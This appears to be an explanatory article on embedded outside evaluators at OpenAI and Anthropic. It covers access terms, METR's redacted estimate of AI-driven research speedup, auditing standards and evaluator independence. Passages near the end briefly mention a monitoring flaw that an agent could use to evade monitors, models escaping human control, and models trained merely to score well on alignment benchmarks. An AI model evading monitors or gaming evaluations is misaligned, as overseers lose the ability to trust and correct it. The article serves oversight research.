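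### Approved employees and no Slack

Several AI safety researchers said OpenAI had not kept Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the organizations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). She considers interviews important because employees can point out what evaluators have overlooked.

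If an OpenAI employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo Research, Apollo has to inform OpenAI before any substantive conversation. This requirement may well deter employees who want to warn the evaluators about a manager.

Apollo Research also can't publish what an employee says unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo's own team establishes it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitor was switched off for a week. If the monitoring records show the gap, Apollo Research can report it. Otherwise it has to ask OpenAI for confirmation, and if OpenAI refuses, Apollo Research can disclose the refusal in its report and explain how it limits the conclusions. The rule keeps rumors out of the report, but it also gives OpenAI some control over facts that only its employees know.

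OpenAI told NPR that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It also said evaluators can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the list. Transluce doesn't dispute the main criticism and says its access is not comparable to an employee's. It says a broader assessment should follow in early 2027. Mowshowitz welcomes the voluntary pilot but points out that OpenAI presented it as fulfilling the White House Accord and did not mention Altman's stronger pledge.

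### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The first major result of these arrangements came on November 5, when METR published its estimate of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's development of new AI. The speedup matters for safety because faster development leaves a company less time to find one model's faults before the next model arrives.

The work lasted from August 12 to October 29 and occupied the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR employees, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR held about fifteen interviews and reviewed data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. It saw scores for unreleased models. But according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), it neither asked for nor received permission to try those models. Anthropic could refuse individual requests, though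 METR got more than it had expected.

The main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. METR found that Anthropic's best score rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before.

The estimate depends a good deal on how METR made it:

| Analysis | Later rate divided by earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 |
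| 95 per cent confidence interval for the main estimate | 1.5 to 2.8 |
| Range across alternative analyses | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4 |

The confidence interval accounts for errors in each model's score but not for the choice of models or for assumptions about how hard the test questions are. Changing those assumptions produced the wider range, and Brinsa reports that most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. METR suggests that the lower figure of 1.4 may arise because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

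Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. The finding covers well-specified tasks, whose results are easy to grade, and might not hold for open-ended work, such as deciding which experiment to run next. AP (2026) shortened the finding to say that Anthropic was developing its AI about twice as quickly as a year earlier, a sentence that omits this limitation.

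METR also judged that AI accounted for most of the current speedup, perhaps 80 per cent, and that faster growth in computing power did not explain it. Anthropic's employees disagreed about how much was due to AI, and one thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. In informal Slack polls, staff estimated, on average, that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR gave these estimates little weight. An engineer who can write the code for an experiment in an hour may still have to wait days for the result.

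### What readers can check

Anthropic could redact any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). This was a broader power than the one Anthropic described in October, perhaps because the work had begun in August. The assessment states that METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. It includes a table of the important evidence that METR could and could not discuss.

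Anthropic said it had removed confidential information that could help other developers move faster. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who oversees the company's safety policy, acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to check. Anthropic's reason for the redactions is somewhat persuasive, because the assessment covered how the company speeds up its research. A detailed account of what worked would help any competitor, and if the danger is that AI development is moving too fast, publishing that account could add to it.

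METR's conclusion is compatible with the published figures, and readers can also compare it with public test scores for released models. But they can't check the scores from unreleased models that made METR more confident that the change was lasting. Nor can they tell why most of the team settled on 2 when the published analyses allow anything from 1.1 to 2.9, because the reasons depend partly on evidence that Anthropic removed. The 80 per cent figure is even harder to assess. METR said readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

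The access still gave the public information it could not have got otherwise. Anthropic's public risk report in August said that AI was speeding up the company's research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR read the private version, which put the central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure was above 2. METR calculated from the private data that one leading indicator implied a speedup of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

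Nobody outside the company could have made that correction. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's own early warning threshold. This review describes all the redactions that mattered to METR's conclusions.

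### The proposed standards

The AI Evaluator Forum sets five conditions for credible embedded evaluation. Evaluators should be independent, represent several kinds of expertise, be open about their methods and terms, be protected from retaliation, and get the same access as a company's highly privileged employees.

OpenAI does well on the second condition, with four organizations working on different problems. Neither company clearly meets the third, which allows redactions only to protect critical interests, such as security and intellectual property. Anthropic's October terms come close, but the November assessment shows how much Anthropic could remove under the broader terms. Transluce's staff can take concerns directly to a board committee, which the Forum also wants. Transluce's description of its access is enough to judge that pilot on the fifth condition.

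The fourth condition is the hardest to meet by contract, because a company can promise not to sue an evaluator over an unflattering report but can hardly promise to keep inviting that evaluator back indefinitely. The Forum also wants funding that would continue after such a report, so the money must come from somewhere other than the company.

Charnock and colleagues, several of whom work at the research organization GovAI, organize the same problem into seven questions that a company and its evaluators should settle in advance. They also recommend an answer to each:

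| Question | Recommendation |
|---|---|
| What can evaluators examine? | At least the monitoring of internal agents, the restrictions on those agents, and the models' alignment (whether they do what their developers intend) |
| How do they gather information? | Through systems, staff and documents, with a reason for every refusal |
| How long do they stay? | Continuously |
| When do they assess? | All the time, with extra investigations after serious incidents |
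| What terms apply? | Written terms on access, security, independence and legal protection |
| What do they publish? | A detailed report at least every three months |
| Whom can they alert? | A senior employee, then the board or a similar body, and eventually a government agency |

OpenAI's pilots cover alignment and monitoring but provide less information about the restrictions on internal agents, although weak restrictions allowed the Hugging Face attack. Reviews of six weeks or four months are also far from continuous. Charnock and colleagues accept repeated shorter reviews as a temporary arrangement, and Transluce's plan to return in 2027 would qualify. METR's ongoing presence at Anthropic is closer to continuous review, but its November assessment covered the pace of research rather than any of the three areas on the list.

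*Frontier AI Auditing*, by Brundage and colleagues, proposes a scale of assurance levels that runs from time-limited audits to continuous verification that would hold up even if the company tried to deceive the auditors. The OpenAI pilots belong near the bottom because they are short. METR's longer stay at Anthropic should rank higher, but it too depends on data the company supplies. To reach the top, evaluators would need ways to detect missing or altered records. METR used one such method in August, when it checked whether random messages matched the transcripts it had received.

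### Examiners inside banks

Amodei and Anthropic compare their evaluators to the government examiners who work inside the largest American banks. Inspectors from the European Central Bank get a lockable office at the bank and read-only access to the relevant systems. The idea is old, and other industries have versions of it, including nuclear power and meat production.

Gyges thinks the comparison with bank examiners is misleading, because Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. A bank can't choose its examiners, dismiss them or edit their findings. Examiners can also order changes, while METR can only recommend them.

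METR's arrangement is more open than bank examination in one respect, since American rules keep bank examiners' reports confidential. The public never learns most of what examiners find, but it doesn't have to, because examiners can make the bank fix the problem. METR has no such power and has to persuade readers, so redactions hinder it more than secrecy hinders a bank examiner.

A law could supply some of the missing authority. Charnock and colleagues cite Illinois's SB 315, which requires large AI developers to hire a third party every year to audit whether they comply with the law. This goes further than the rules in California and New York. Under such a law, a company could still replace its auditor, but it would have to hire another.

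### Who counts as independent

Gyges also argues that METR is too close to the companies. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it works from a research center that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant would generally have a conflict of interest if she had lived with or dated the people whose books she audited. Gyges thinks the same standard would probably require METR to withdraw from assessing Anthropic.

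METR's published work is the best evidence on the other side. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR found that a staff survey provided little evidence of the level of risk, and that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR said it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on the report's evidence alone, and accepted it only because other evidence had appeared since.

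An organization that mainly wanted to please Anthropic would probably not have published that. But readers can't tell from the review whether METR sometimes softens a criticism to protect its access, and after the OpenAI investigation METR acknowledged feeling that kind of pressure. Social ties also matter most in decisions readers can't see, such as how hard an evaluator presses for one more document.

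Some other evaluators have closer business ties to the companies. Accenture formed a business group with Anthropic in December 2025 to bring Claude to corporate clients, and Anthropic pays Accenture for the evaluation. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic acknowledged pooled or government funding would be better. Under the Forum's conditions, an evaluator shouldn't have other significant business with the company, so Accenture would probably not qualify.

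Goodfire is a less clear case. Mowshowitz says its role looks much like contract work for OpenAI. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned this down. The refusal is evidence of Goodfire's independence, but OpenAI remains a potential customer. Goodfire's work isn't an audit, though it may still make models safer, which is a good reason to do it.

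Anthropic says evaluators need both expertise and independence, but the most competent evaluators often have the most ties, as the European Commission may find when it appoints experts. Hugging Face's policy chief, Irene Solaiman, stressed that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Social ties matter less when a test is repeatable, because a second team can run it and compare results, but a judgment based on fifteen private interviews is much harder to repeat.

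### Secrets and legal risks

Evaluators working in a company's office inevitably learn things outside their assignment, for example by overhearing a conversation about the next model. Charnock and colleagues suggest company laptops, separate rooms, checks on what leaves the building, and a waiting period before an evaluator can join a competitor. Some senior American bank examiners must wait a year before working for a bank they supervised. Charnock and colleagues argue that an evaluator bound by a similar rule could in some respects be a smaller risk than an employee, who may be free to move directly to a rival. OpenAI's announcement includes such waiting periods.

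An evaluator's notes could also end up in a lawsuit against the AI company. After a data breach at Capital One, a federal court ordered the bank to hand over a security consultant's report on the causes. As long as embedding is voluntary, only the companies that take part face this risk. Giving evaluators' notes the protection that keeps air-accident reports out of lawsuits for damages would reduce the risk, but it would also deny injured people some of the evidence.

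Charnock and colleagues mention another way to reassure companies, a clause that would let them withdraw before the findings come out. This seems a bad bargain for the public, because a company would be most likely to use the clause when the findings were worst. The clause would amount to the veto that Anthropic gave up.

### A few insiders or many outsiders

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators at OpenAI, argues in her own name against relying too much on expert verdicts. She points out that there is no settled method for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. Companies report results on alignment benchmarks, but it is hard to tell whether training simply taught the models to do well on those benchmarks. Without established rules like those an accountant uses to check a company's books, an AI evaluator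 has to decide what the evidence means. Other researchers can't dispute or improve on that decision if they haven't seen the evidence.

The flaw that METR found in Anthropic's monitoring is a good argument for letting outside evaluators work inside AI companies. Researchers who could only question the model might never have discovered the environment variable. Publishing the flaw before Anthropic fixed it could have helped an agent or an intruder evade the monitors, but describing it afterward would do little harm and could help other companies find the same mistake.

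Evidence about the speed of research is harder to release, because it stays valuable to competitors for longer. But that value fades eventually, since models are replaced within months. If Anthropic published the evidence behind METR's estimate after a year or two, other researchers could at least find out how good METR's judgment had been. Companies can also release some data directly, which lets any researcher analyze it without an invitation. OpenAI later published figures on its models' perplexity (a measure of how well they predict text) over time, which Mowshowitz called an excellent sign.

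The AI Evaluator Forum and Transluce both say embedded evaluation should add to public research, not replace it. The loan applicant still depends on public research, because none of the announced assignments inside the two companies covers lending.
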